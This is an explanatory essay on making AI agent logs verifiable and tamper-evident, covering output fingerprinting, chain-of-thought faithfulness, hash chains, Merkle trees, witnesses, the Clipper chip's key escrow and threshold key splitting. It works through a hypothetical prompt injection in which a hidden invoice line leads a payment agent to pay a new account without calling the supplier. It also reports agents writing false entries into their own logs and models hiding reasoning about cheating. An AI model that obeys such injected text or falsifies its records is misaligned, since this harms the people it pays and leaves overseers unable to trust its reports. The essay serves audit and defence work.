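### Checking a log despite the variation

If exact replay isn't possible, investigators can still check whether a recorded answer plausibly came from the stated model. TOPLOC does this with a small fingerprint of the model's internal states. For every 32 new tokens, it packs the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the last layer's output into 258 bytes. Saving the layer's full output for those tokens would take 262 KB for Llama 3.1-8B. The fingerprints for a 100,000-token run would total about 0.8 MB.

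The method works because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. Ong and colleagues compared original runs with recomputed ones for 2,000 requests. At the 2,048th token, the exponent, which sets a number's rough size, matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values. TOPLOC caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their experiments, with no false alarms. If someone deleted the hidden line from the stored invoice, the fingerprint made during the original run should no longer match the recomputed values.

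*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that TOPLOC misses subtler changes, such as some compression of the weights. It also points out a more basic weakness, that a dishonest provider could write any text, run it through the real model and save perfectly matching fingerprints. The fingerprints therefore don't prove that the model wrote the text. In the invoice case, the firm couldn't do this alone, because the developer runs the model, but a firm that runs an open model on its own computers could.

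Token-DiFR uses the random seed. An investigator feeds the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model, recreates the original random choices from the seed, and checks which token the model should have chosen at each position. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. After 300 tokens, Token-DiFR could distinguish a model with heavily compressed weights from the original almost perfectly. A variant that uses fingerprints of internal states needed only two tokens, but it can't check the choice of tokens.

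Token-DiFR provides good evidence that a provider ran the right model with the right settings, but it is less certain to expose a single edited line. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on wrong settings and simulated software faults, not forged records, and they say one token rarely carries enough information for a reliable verdict. An invented account number might stand out because the model would have been very unlikely to write it. But if the forger had also put that number in the stored invoice, the model would probably have copied it, and the forged record could pass the check.

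### What a chain of thought can prove

Replaying a log can establish what the model wrote, but investigators still have to decide how far to trust its chain of thought. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews the evidence. In one common type of experiment, researchers put a hint in a question, and models frequently give the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Similarly, the hidden line in the invoice may have affected the agent even if its chain of thought never mentions it. Models can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

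The same review also cites 2025 work in favour of the chain of thought, which found that it tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task. That is a reason to trust the Hugging Face transcripts more than a payment agent's reasoning, because breaking into a company takes many steps that a model may have to work out in writing, while copying an account number from an invoice takes hardly any. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes unfaithful reasoning as a direct path from prompt to answer that bypasses a plausible-looking chain of thought.

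If the agent wrote that it was skipping the call because of an instruction in the invoice, this would be fairly strong evidence that the instruction was the cause. If it didn't mention the instruction, that would be weak evidence that something else was. Training can make this evidence weaker still, since Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it. Investigators would want to check the training records to see whether the developer had trained the model this way, because the inference log wouldn't show it.

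Investigators could test the hidden line's effect more directly by running the agent 100 times on the recorded input and 100 times on a copy without the line, with simulated tools so that no money moves. If the agent paid the new account in most of the first set and none of the second, the line was almost certainly the cause. Repeating the runs also accounts for ordinary variation in outputs. Investigators should count payments and not expect matching explanations, because larger models can give consistent answers while their reasoning varies, according to research summarised in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026).

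### What internal states could add

Repeated runs could show that the hidden line caused the payment, but not why the model complied. Ezell and colleagues left the same question open about EchoLeak. If the chain of thought doesn't answer it, the model's internal states might.

Researchers are trying to use a model's internal states to detect reasoning that its written chain of thought misrepresents or leaves out. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) translates these states into representative words, layer by layer, and compares them with the visible reasoning as it progresses. The results suggest that unfaithful reasoning differs in how meaning develops across the layers, rather than at any single layer. A recorder that saved only the last layer would miss most of this, so the small fingerprints used for checking logs cannot replace replay.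 *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) combines internal signals with behavioural ones, such as whether answers stay the same when someone rewords the question. It aims to detect whether a model did any unwritten reasoning, which falls well short of determining what that reasoning was.

Internal states would matter much more if developers adopted latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps without writing them down. A log of such a model would contain no chain of thought. *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough* (2026) studied this kind of reasoning in models with 124 million and about a billion weights, which are tiny by current standards. It cites earlier work showing that models sometimes make little use of these hidden steps and rely on shortcuts, so even a correct reading of the steps might not explain the answer.

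Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat findings from inside a model as indicators, not automatic proof of a cause. Methods for examining the internals of large models are often approximate, depend on the analyst's assumptions and are difficult for others to reproduce. It would be risky for a court to rely on these findings today to decide who owes the supplier $84,000. Such uncertain evidence hardly justifies storing huge volumes of internal states, but it makes sense to keep the much smaller amount of data needed for replay. If better methods arrive before the case ends, investigators can apply them to the old log, provided the developer still has the weights.

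## Proving that a log is complete and unaltered

In the invoice case, the payments firm keeps the evidence of its own mistake. It has 48 days to change the log before the supplier writes. An intruder in the firm's systems could also change the log to hide the break-in. An AI agent can put false entries in its own record, as agents did in the Hugging Face breach.

Encryption doesn't prove that a log is unaltered. The firm needs the encryption key to add entries, so it could encrypt a forged entry and replace the original with it, even though it can't read the original.

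### Hashes and hash chains

The fingerprint in step two of the escrow scheme is a cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into 32 bytes, and the same text always gives the same 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so a forger can't write a new invoice that has the same hash as the old one.

In a hash chain, the software computes each hash from the entry and the previous hash:

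hash 5,000 = H(entry 5,000, hash 4,999)

Suppose entry 5,000 is the payment and the log has since grown to 90,000 entries. If an employee changes only the account number in entry 5,000, the chain reveals the edit. But an employee with full access to the log can also recompute that entry's hash and the 85,000 later ones, probably in seconds. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), which sets out requirements for AI systems that test computer security, points out that a chain on its own reveals only local edits. The firm must also regularly deposit the latest hash with an outsider. If the outsider has held hash 6,000 since the evening of 3 March, a chain in which the payment was rewritten after that can't match it.

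That outsider has to be independent of the company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that people still have to trust the company if it runs the append-only log. The company can use a timestamping service or a public log instead. The interval between deposits also matters, because a company that deposits a hash every hour has up to an hour to alter new entries before the next deposit.

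### Protecting old entries after a break-in

Computing a hash requires no secret, so an intruder can do it as easily as the firm. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), add a secret key that keeps changing. They assume that an attacker might take over the machine that keeps the log, and that it only occasionally contacts a trusted machine elsewhere. Both machines start with the same key. For each entry, the logging machine takes four steps:

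1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret key and encrypts the entry.
2. It adds the encrypted entry to the hash chain.
3. It uses the secret key to compute an authentication code for the chain so far. Nobody without that key can produce the right code.
4. It hashes the secret key to make the next one, then permanently erases the old one.

Each key is a hash of the one before it, and nobody can reverse a hash, so an intruder who breaks in at entry 6,000 finds the current key but can't recover the one for entry 5,000. Without that key, they can't read entry 5,000 or forge a replacement with a valid code. Cryptographers call this forward security. The trusted machine can still check and read every entry, because it kept the first key and can compute all the others from it.

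Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that nothing protects entries written after the break-in. The intruder can also delete old entries, and the trusted machine will detect this only when it next communicates with the compromised one. If the connection is fast and reliable, it is better to send every entry off the logging machine immediately, which a payments firm with an online agent could usually do.

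In an escrow scheme, whoever holds the first key determines whom the log is protected against. If the firm runs the trusted machine, forward security protects the firm from intruders but doesn't protect the supplier from the firm. A custodian could hold the key instead, but anyone who has it can forge entries as well as read them, so the firm should still deposit hashes elsewhere. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes. If the firm and its bank did this daily, neither could rewrite old entries without the other's help.

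### Merkle trees

A chain is inefficient when a court needs only one entry. To show that entry 5,000 belongs to a chain of 90,000, the firm must supply data for all 85,000 entries that follow. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) uses a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes every entry, then hashes those results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. This hash, called the root, changes if any entry changes.

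Take a log of eight entries in which the payment is number 4. An investigator who has the payment entry and the root needs three more hashes:

1. The hash of entry 3, which combines with the payment's hash to give the hash for entries 3 and 4.
2. The hash for entries 1 and 2, which gives the hash for entries 1 to 4.
3. The hash for entries 5 to 8, which gives the root.

If the result matches the deposited root, the payment entry is genuine in the sense that nobody has changed it since the deposit. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 2³⁰ records, or about a billion, needs 30:

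30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

A chain of the same length would need about 17 GB on average. Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a 3 KB proof for a log of 80 million events, while a chain might need 800 MB. The prototype could add 1,750 events per second on a single processor core of the time, so computing power is unlikely to be an obstacle.

Short proofs also help with privacy. Custodians can release the payment entry with its 960-byte proof, which reveals nothing about other suppliers' invoices if the software mixed random data into each entry before hashing it. A company can also delete the contents of old entries but keep their hashes, as *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that controls what agents may do, does, so that auditors can still verify the chain.

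The firm can use the same tree to prove that today's log contains all of last week's entries, unchanged and in the same order. Under the rules in Laurie, Messeri and Stradling's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), the proof needs at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries.

### Witnesses

A dishonest firm could keep two logs, then give the custodians the root of one and the court the root of the other. Each log, checked on its own, would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log operator could get around their checks this way.

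Usually, outside witnesses sign the roots. Before signing a new root, a witness requires proof that the new version of the log contains everything in the version it last signed. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, one witness is enough to show that a log is append-only, but exposing two conflicting versions takes several. If a root needs signatures from four of seven witnesses, any two groups of signers share at least one witness, and an honest witness in both groups would refuse to sign conflicting roots.

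Witnesses see only the roots, so they learn none of the payments firm's secrets, but they also can't check whether the entries are true. Public witness networks are still small. transparency.dev lists 15 devices in one network, all from the same team's project. Google's operator page on the site lists test witnesses and describes a production witness as still in preparation.

### Certificate Transparency

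Merkle trees already work at internet scale. Browsers check that a website is genuine using certificates issued by organisations called certificate authorities. In 2011 attackers hacked DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued hundreds of certificates with its keys. Certificate Transparency, introduced in 2013, has authorities submit their certificates to public logs built on Merkle trees, so that website owners can look for ones they didn't request.

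More than a dozen log services now operate, according to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025). Let's Encrypt, which issues most publicly trusted certificates, was paying nearly a million dollars a year to run its older logs, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025). Each database held six months of data and took up 7 to 10 terabytes. A newer design stores the tree as ordinary files, and one operator estimates that such a log costs about $10,000 a year. A payments firm would have far fewer records.

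Browsers generally reject a certificate without proof that a log has accepted it, so a certificate that an authority leaves out of the logs is of little use. AI logs have no equivalent rule, but a bank could create one by refusing an AI agent's payments unless each comes with a signed receipt from the log. The receipt would show only that the firm had logged something about the payment, and the entry could still omit the invoice.

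Someone also has to check the log for false or missing entries. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued twelve unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a public service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the company did not notice them until September 2025, although they appeared in public logs and Cloudflare runs its own service for spotting such certificates. Nobody can routinely read a sealed log, so a false or missing entry might well go unnoticed until a court opened the log.

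### False and missing entries

All these methods can show that an entry hasn't changed since the firm deposited a hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it or that the log is complete. Kelsey wrote that cryptographic logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written", in an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006). *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

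*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a log alone can't rule out missing entries. Applied to the invoice case, the proof compares two possible versions of March. In one, the agent made 40 payments and confirmed every new account by phone. In the other, it also made a 41st payment to a new account without calling, and the firm didn't log it. The two logs are identical, including their hashes and witnessed roots. Someone who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both cases, so they can never safely conclude that the agent confirmed every account. It's easier to prove that the agent failed to confirm an account, because one payment to a new account is enough if a complete and independent record of calls contains none for it.

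In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on a coding agent. They added a hash chain to its log, then made the agent's scaffolding leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, the scaffolding rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This fault or a similar one affected 19 of SWE-agent's 28 runs in one set of tests, and the saved records showed no sign of a gap.

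Careful reading is a poor substitute for a complete record because readers miss many alterations. When Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. A human panel flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

### Comparing the log with other records

A much better approach is to keep a second record where the agent and its scaffolding can't reach it. Dai and colleagues recorded everything that passed between the scaffolding and the model, as well as the programs that ran, then compared this record with the agent's log to find events that had been omitted from the log or fabricated. In the strictest test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks were all coding jobs of at most seven minutes, so the method may be harder to apply to an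 agent that works for days across many services.

The model provider's own copies of the calls matched the outside record exactly, so a developer could keep the second record for a firm that uses its API. Under zero data retention, the developer would have no text to compare, but if the firm agreed, it could keep a hash of each request and answer. Those hashes would be enough to check the firm's version.

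In the invoice case, other companies also hold useful records that the firm can't edit. The bank has a list of every payment and account number. The phone company's records should show whether anyone called the supplier. The developer's bill should show roughly how many tokens the firm used, and if that is far more than the log contains, something is probably missing. None of these records shows why the agent paid.

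A mismatch doesn't always reveal what went wrong. In Zhao's hypothetical case, a signed log lists three emails from an agent, but the company's mail server shows four. The agent may have bypassed the log, the software may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record shows who sent the extra email. Giving each agent its own account would rule out some of these explanations.

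Sequence numbers are easy to add to a log. *aiAuthZ* numbers every entry and reports any gaps, but this detects a missing entry only if the software assigns the number before the entry can be lost. SWE-agent's refused replies never reached its log, so numbering the saved entries would have left no gap. Sequence numbers also can't show that someone has cut off the end of a log, unless every complete log must end with a special closing entry, as in Schneier and Kelsey's design.

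Auditors could also pick payments at random from the bank's list and ask for the matching log entries. If they check 2% of payments and 100 entries are missing, they have an 87% chance of finding at least one. If only the entry for the $84,000 payment is missing, the chance is 2%. Random audits are likely to catch a firm that regularly omits entries, but they will probably miss a single deletion. For auditors to match payments to a sealed log without involving the custodians, the firm would have to leave payment references and times unencrypted.

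### How agent software keeps logs today

Few agents come with any of these protections. Dai and colleagues had an AI model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software. Three had an append-only log written by the same software, and the other 13 lacked even that. A model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 of the 16 frameworks.

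Many logs are also easy to alter. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, tested four popular agents that run on a user's own computer, mostly with the recommended settings. On three of them, including one designed for security, an attacker who could only send messages to the agent tampered with the agent's log. Pirch and colleagues recommend append-only or tamper-evident storage that only the agent's core software can write to.

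If a company kept only an agent's own account of its work, an investigator would be missing most of what happened. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared such accounts with full logs from 5,115 sessions and found that they mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Some omission is expected, because a summary should be shorter than a log.

Zhao discusses a draft internet standard for agent identity that would require tamper-evident audit records. The draft's minimum list of fields includes the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. A payments firm could therefore meet the minimum with a log that omits the account that received the $84,000.

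## The Clipper chip and how its key escrow failed

The supplier can't use even a complete and unaltered log if the custodians' key won't open it. The Clipper chip, the first large key escrow scheme, had a weakness of this kind. The US government announced the chip in April 1993. It was meant to give telephone users strong encryption while letting police with a wiretap order recover the keys. Few people outside government wanted one, and by the end of the decade the government had abandoned it.

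### The government's case

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's public cipher. Matt Blaze, then starting out as a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use the device to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, designed an alternative that let police decrypt calls. The government persuaded AT&T to switch to it, partly by agreeing to buy many of the new phones at over $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model.

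Officials thought they had three options, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). They could do nothing and risk losing the ability to wiretap, promote weak encryption that would leave everyone exposed, or promote strong encryption with escrowed keys. The third option was reasonable in theory. Most calls had no encryption, so anyone could listen in by attaching clips to the wires in an apartment building's basement. Clipper would have stopped that. Its cipher, Skipjack, used 80-bit keys where DES used 56-bit ones, which gave an attacker about 17 million times as many keys to try. Police would also have had to ask outside custodians for each key, and the resulting records would have deterred officers from tapping phones without permission.

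Officials hoped to catch criminals who were careless enough to use whatever encryption was in the shops, and accepted that others would find something else.

### An encrypted call

The system used three sorts of key, all 80 bits long.

| Key | Who had it | What it encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two phones, for one call | The conversation |
| Unit key | One chip, permanently; each custodian held one component | The copy of the session key meant for the police |
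| Family key | Every chip, and the police decoding machine | The whole field that carried that copy |

The two custodians were the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and a division of the Treasury. Officers from both had to be in the room when a contractor programmed the chips. A computer there split each unit key into two components using the exclusive-or operation, which compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If one component began 0110 and the other 1100, the unit key began 1010. A custodian with only one component could not rule out any possible key.

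*Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, describes how a Clipper call worked. Smid managed the escrow programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers.

1. A caller pressed a button, and the two phones agreed on a session key.
2. Each chip built a Law Enforcement Access Field, or LEAF, of 128 bits. It contained the session key encrypted with the unit key (80 bits), the chip's serial number (32 bits) and a checksum (16 bits), a short value for detecting errors or tampering. The chip then encrypted all of this with the family key.
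3. Each phone sent its LEAF to the other.
4. The receiving chip opened the LEAF with the family key and tested the checksum. If the test failed, the chip would not decrypt the call.
5. The chips encrypted the conversation in both directions with Skipjack.

The receiving phone already had the session key, so it didn't need the LEAF. The test in step four was meant to make callers send a field useful only to the police.

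### A wiretap

Once police had a court order, the phone company would route the line to them. If the call was encrypted, they would feed it into a special computer that decrypted the LEAF with the family key and displayed the chip's serial number. They would then send both custodians a certificate stating that number and the wiretap's legal authority and duration. A government lawyer would also confirm that the wiretap was lawful.

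Two officers from each custodian would take its component of the chip's unit key from a double-locked safe and carry it to the police on a floppy disk. The special computer would combine the components into the unit key, use that to decrypt the session key, and use the session key to decrypt the call. One chip's unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation. The police had to erase the unit key when their authority ran out and confirm this to the custodians. An automated version was supposed to cut the process to two hours. As of September 1994, the custodians had not released any keys for real use.

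These precautions were thorough, but the unit key never changed. Anyone who obtained it could decrypt any recording of the chip's calls, past or future. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records an industry group's objection to this and NIST's reply that administrative procedures would control the key's use and that future chips could add technical limits. The payments firm would have the same problem if it didn't use separate keys for separate days or jobs.

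### Blaze's 42-minute search

The NSA gave Blaze sample computer cards containing Capstone, a related chip with the same escrow feature, meant for email and files. Unlike the phone, the cards let their owner's software send data straight to the chip. Blaze used the cards to find out how the chip made people send a genuine LEAF.

The receiving chip didn't have the sender's unit key, so it couldn't decrypt the copy of the session key to check it. It could only test the checksum, which depended on the session key, a starting value for the cipher and the rest of the LEAF. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing, and a user could test as many strings as they liked on their own chip.

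Blaze (1994), in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, timed each test at about 38 milliseconds, so the average search would take

65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds,

or about 42 minutes. Sixty cards working together would need less than 45 seconds. The recipient's chip would then accept the false LEAF and decrypt the message normally. Police who opened the same LEAF would find a valid checksum, a random serial number and no usable session key.

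Blaze had not broken Skipjack, and his method didn't help anyone eavesdrop. If anything, users who sent a false LEAF were safer, because they had removed one way of reading their messages. The method was impractical for phone calls. Few callers would wait 42 minutes, and Denning and Smid pointed out that AT&T's phone had no connection for testing LEAFs and timed out if a valid one didn't arrive quickly. NIST (1994) responded that escrow had met its basic design objective. That was a fair defence of the phone but not of the card, which the government intended for email, where a 42-minute delay might not matter.

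The flaw was also fixable. Denning and Smid expected production cards to pause or lock after too many false LEAFs, although Blaze warned that an attacker could then disable an honest user's card by adding noise to the line. A longer checksum would have been a better fix, because with 32 bits the same search would take one card about five years. The LEAF had no spare room, but Blaze suggested making room by leaving out 16 bits of the encrypted session key and having the police try all 65,536 possibilities, which would take a few seconds at most.

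No checksum could stop two people who were both determined to avoid escrow. They could encrypt a message with another cipher first, or have the receiving card generate a LEAF for itself so the sender never transmitted one. Denning and Smid worried less about this, because such people could use a different product. Frankel and Yung later attacked Clipper and several newer escrow designs in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*.

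### Why few people bought it

The New York Times put Blaze's discovery on its front page, but Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed anyway. Well before his discovery, NIST received 298 comments on the proposed standard from companies, trade groups and individuals, nearly all of them opposed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had collected 225 of these, so they weren't a fair sample of the public, but they do show what potential customers disliked. The Secretary of Commerce approved the standard for voluntary use in February 1994.

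Over 200 of the comments objected that Skipjack was secret. NIST answered that it had to be, because anyone who knew the cipher could build a product that used it without escrow. The government let a few outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, and they found no significant risk of a backdoor, but everyone else had to trust their findings. Secrecy also restricted the cipher to tamper-resistant chips, just as encryption in software was becoming almost free. NIST cited estimates that a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend could still extract the design from a chip in one to four years.

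Many people didn't trust the custodians either. Both were part of the executive branch, and one of them, the Treasury, could conduct its own wiretaps. The National Research Council noted that the rules for releasing keys set no specific penalties for violations. If officials violated the rules, defendants couldn't get the wiretap evidence excluded on those grounds. Critics also feared that escrow was a first step towards banning other encryption. The administration promised that it wasn't, but couldn't bind later administrations.

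Buyers abroad had even less reason to want a phone whose keys the US government held. US law treated strong encryption as a munition, so American manufacturers needed a licence to export it. The government offered easier exports for Clipper products, but this was little help if foreign customers wouldn't buy them.

Buyers had plenty of alternatives, including versions of the phone that AT&T sold with its own ciphers and no escrow. By early 1996 AT&T had sold 10,000 to 15,000 phones across the whole range, and the model with only a Clipper chip had gone mainly to the US government. NIST had estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. For 15,000 phones, the running cost would be more than $1,000 per phone per year, about the price of the phone. That comparison is a little unfair, because the same custodians also held keys for the computer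 cards, and the NSA had invited bids for 750,000 of those.

### From key escrow to key recovery

In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore offered to work with industry on a replacement. It would be voluntary and exportable, could run in software, would not depend on a secret cipher, and could use private custodians. In 1995 the administration proposed easing export controls on software with keys of up to 64 bits, rather than the 40 bits it normally allowed, if the products were "properly escrowed". Under the draft rules, a product would not encrypt anything until its user had deposited a key with an approved custodian, and it would work only with other products that met the rules.

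Companies were already selling similar products, which became known as key recovery, for their customers' own use. In one design, the software encrypted each file's key with the public key of a data recovery centre and attached the result to the file. The centre held no customer keys. When a customer lost a key or a court ordered access, the centre decrypted the attached copy and handed over the key. Another product could split a master key among up to 255 trustees, an early commercial use of the threshold schemes that an escrowed log would need.

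A 16-member committee wrote the National Research Council's 1996 report, and 13 of the members had clearance to see classified material. The committee recommended that the government try escrow for its own communications but stop promoting it aggressively to everyone else. It argued that nobody had experience running escrow on a large scale, and that the people with the most to hide could easily avoid it. It also thought that imposing one solution could hold back new products, and that nobody yet knew what customers would accept.

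The committee distinguished between escrow for stored files and escrow for phone calls, a difference that matters for AI logs. Companies want a spare key to their stored files because employees leave and people forget passwords, but they have little use for a spare key to a call that has already ended. Police with a warrant or subpoena could therefore get many stored records through recovery systems that companies had bought for their own use, but few customers would choose escrow for their calls.

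The government was still pursuing key recovery in November 1998, when NIST's *Requirements for Key Recovery Products* (1998) contained a draft federal standard for recovering the keys to stored files and messages. By then the NSA had published Skipjack. At the end of the decade, the government relaxed its export rules so that companies could sell mass-market products with strong encryption abroad without escrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* (2001) reported that the new policy seemed to satisfy industry, while privacy groups remained worried about surveillance. NIST did not withdraw its *Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) as obsolete until October 2015.

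For at least a decade, encryption hindered the police less than they had feared. Blaze cites the federal wiretap report for 2010, in which investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They could often find an unencrypted copy on somebody's computer. These figures are from before messaging apps commonly encrypted everything by default, so they don't show how much encryption hinders wiretaps today.

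### Four lessons for sealed logs

The design of an escrowed AI log should be public. Clipper's designers had to keep its cipher secret to stop people from using it without escrow, but a sealed log can use an ordinary published cipher and keep only the keys secret. Cryptographers have followed this principle since Auguste Kerckhoffs set it out in 1883. If the log's custodians can't let outsiders study how the system works, that is a good reason not to trust it.

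An escrowed log's access field needs to be bound to the data. The log's equivalent of the LEAF is the copy of each day's key that the payments firm encrypts for the custodians. If the firm's software saves the wrong key there, by accident or on purpose, the custodians can't open the entries even if they do everything right. A hash chain won't reveal the wrong key, so an outsider needs some way to confirm, before any dispute, that the custodians can open the real entries and not just a sample the firm has prepared.

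Some firms will probably evade escrow by running agents without a log, just as callers could avoid the Clipper chip by buying a different phone. But wiretaps are aimed at people who already have something to hide, while many AI incidents are accidents. The payments firm, for example, had no particular reason to switch off its log on 3 March. Escrow could therefore work better for accidents than it did for wiretaps, though it would still need a penalty for firms whose logs are missing.

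An escrow scheme for inference logs should settle who pays. Clipper's buyers were asked to pay for a feature that benefited the police. The payments firm would similarly pay for storage and custodians so that a supplier could one day use the log against it. The business case for key recovery doesn't justify this expense, because a firm that wants its own records can keep a readable copy. Most firms probably won't buy a sealed log unless a bank, an insurer, a large customer or the law requires one.

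## Encrypting the log and dividing the key

A modern sealed log gives each session its own key, whereas Clipper's unit keys never changed. A session here is one job, such as processing one invoice.

### A key for each session

1. When the session starts, the payments firm's software generates a random 256-bit session key.
2. It encrypts each entry with AES-256, a standard cipher that uses the same key to lock and unlock.
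3. It encrypts the session key with the custodians' escrow public key and stores the result, called a wrapped key, next to the entries. Only the matching private key can unwrap it, and the custodians hold that in shares.
4. When the session ends, it erases the plain session key.

The firm stores the encrypted entries and the wrapped key, but it can't unwrap the key to read the entries. If a judge orders the release of the 3 March session, the custodians unwrap that session's key and hand it over. The session keys are random and unrelated, so this key can't decrypt any other session. An investigator who wanted to read the next invoice would have to guess among 2²⁵⁶ possible keys. The private key must stay with the custodians because it can unwrap every session key.

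While a session is running, the unencrypted key is in the firm's computer memory, where an intruder could copy it. An agent that works for weeks should therefore start a new session, with a new key, at least once a day. Encrypting the log protects people from the firm's curious staff and from later break-ins, but not from a firm that plans to cheat from the start, because it could keep a copy of each key or a second, readable log.

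The firm might also wrap the wrong key, the weakness that Blaze exploited in Clipper. *Scalable Key-Escrow* (Damgård, 2003) describes a system in which users prove to everyone that the custodians could decrypt the users' encrypted data. The custodians need only one shared secret, whereas Clipper's two custodians had to store a key component for every chip. The police learn nothing new about a user's private key from decrypted sessions, however many they see. In a sealed log, a proof like this would show that the custodians could recover the wrapped key, but not that this key decrypts the entries. Custodians could check that by opening a few random sessions, though this would somewhat reduce the privacy of the people in them.

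### Splitting a secret into shares

Clipper needed both custodians' components, so the unit key could not be recovered if either was lost. Adi Shamir's threshold scheme can recover a key even when some of its pieces are missing. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line

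f(x) = 7 + 3x modulo 11.

The secret is the line's height at x = 0. The shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13, which leaves 2
- f(3) = 16, which leaves 5

The custodians with shares 10 and 2 can calculate the slope as 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then go back one step from the first share to get the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. Shares 2 and 5 also differ by 3, and going back two steps from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which is again 7 modulo 11. Shares 10 and 5 are two steps apart and differ by −5, which is 6 modulo 11, so the slope is again 3 and the secret is 7.

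A custodian who has only the 10 learns nothing about the secret. It could be 0 with a slope of 10, 1 with a slope of 9, and so on through all 11 possibilities, which are equally likely however much computing power the custodian has. Real schemes work the same way with numbers of about 77 digits. To require three custodians, the dealer uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

The secret can also be calculated directly, since for any line it is twice the first share minus the second. Here, that gives 2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Because recovery takes only multiplication and addition, some kinds of encryption let each custodian apply its share to a wrapped session key separately. The combined results unlock that one session key, and nobody assembles the private key. The custodians can also generate the private key jointly at the start, so nobody has to trust a dealer.

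### Three of five

Suppose, for illustration, that over the life of a log each custodian has a 5% chance of leaking its share and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to act when a court asks.

| Custodians needed | Chance that enough shares leak to open the log | Chance that a lawful order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | Almost zero | 41% |

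A three-of-five split does well on both counts, but only if the custodians fail independently. If all five keep their shares in the same model of hardware vault, one flaw could expose every share.

For the payments firm, the five shares might go to a court, the financial regulator, the firm itself, an independent auditor and a consumer group. The firm can hold a share even though it may be at fault, because one share in five can neither open the log nor keep it shut, and the firm is the most likely to notice that an order would expose another customer's secrets. The auditor is less independent if the firm pays its fees. The court and the regulator are both public bodies, as Clipper's two custodians were, although the court is outside the executive branch. If the judge who issues the order also controls the court's share, the order and the share amount to one check, so a separate court office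 should hold the share.

If the firm and its auditor vote together, and the court and the regulator vote together against them, the consumer group has the deciding vote. It probably also has the smallest security budget of the five, so a scheme that depends on it would have to pay for the group's security, and perhaps for a lawyer to read the orders.

Any three custodians who collude can unwrap every session key, and the cryptography leaves no record of it. They would still need the encrypted log, which the firm stores. Keeping the shares and the log in different places therefore protects against hackers, but less so against a regulator with the power to inspect the firm. Three custodians can also block an order by refusing to act. That is useful if the order is unlawful, and if it is lawful, a court can punish them for refusing, at least when they are in the same country as the court.

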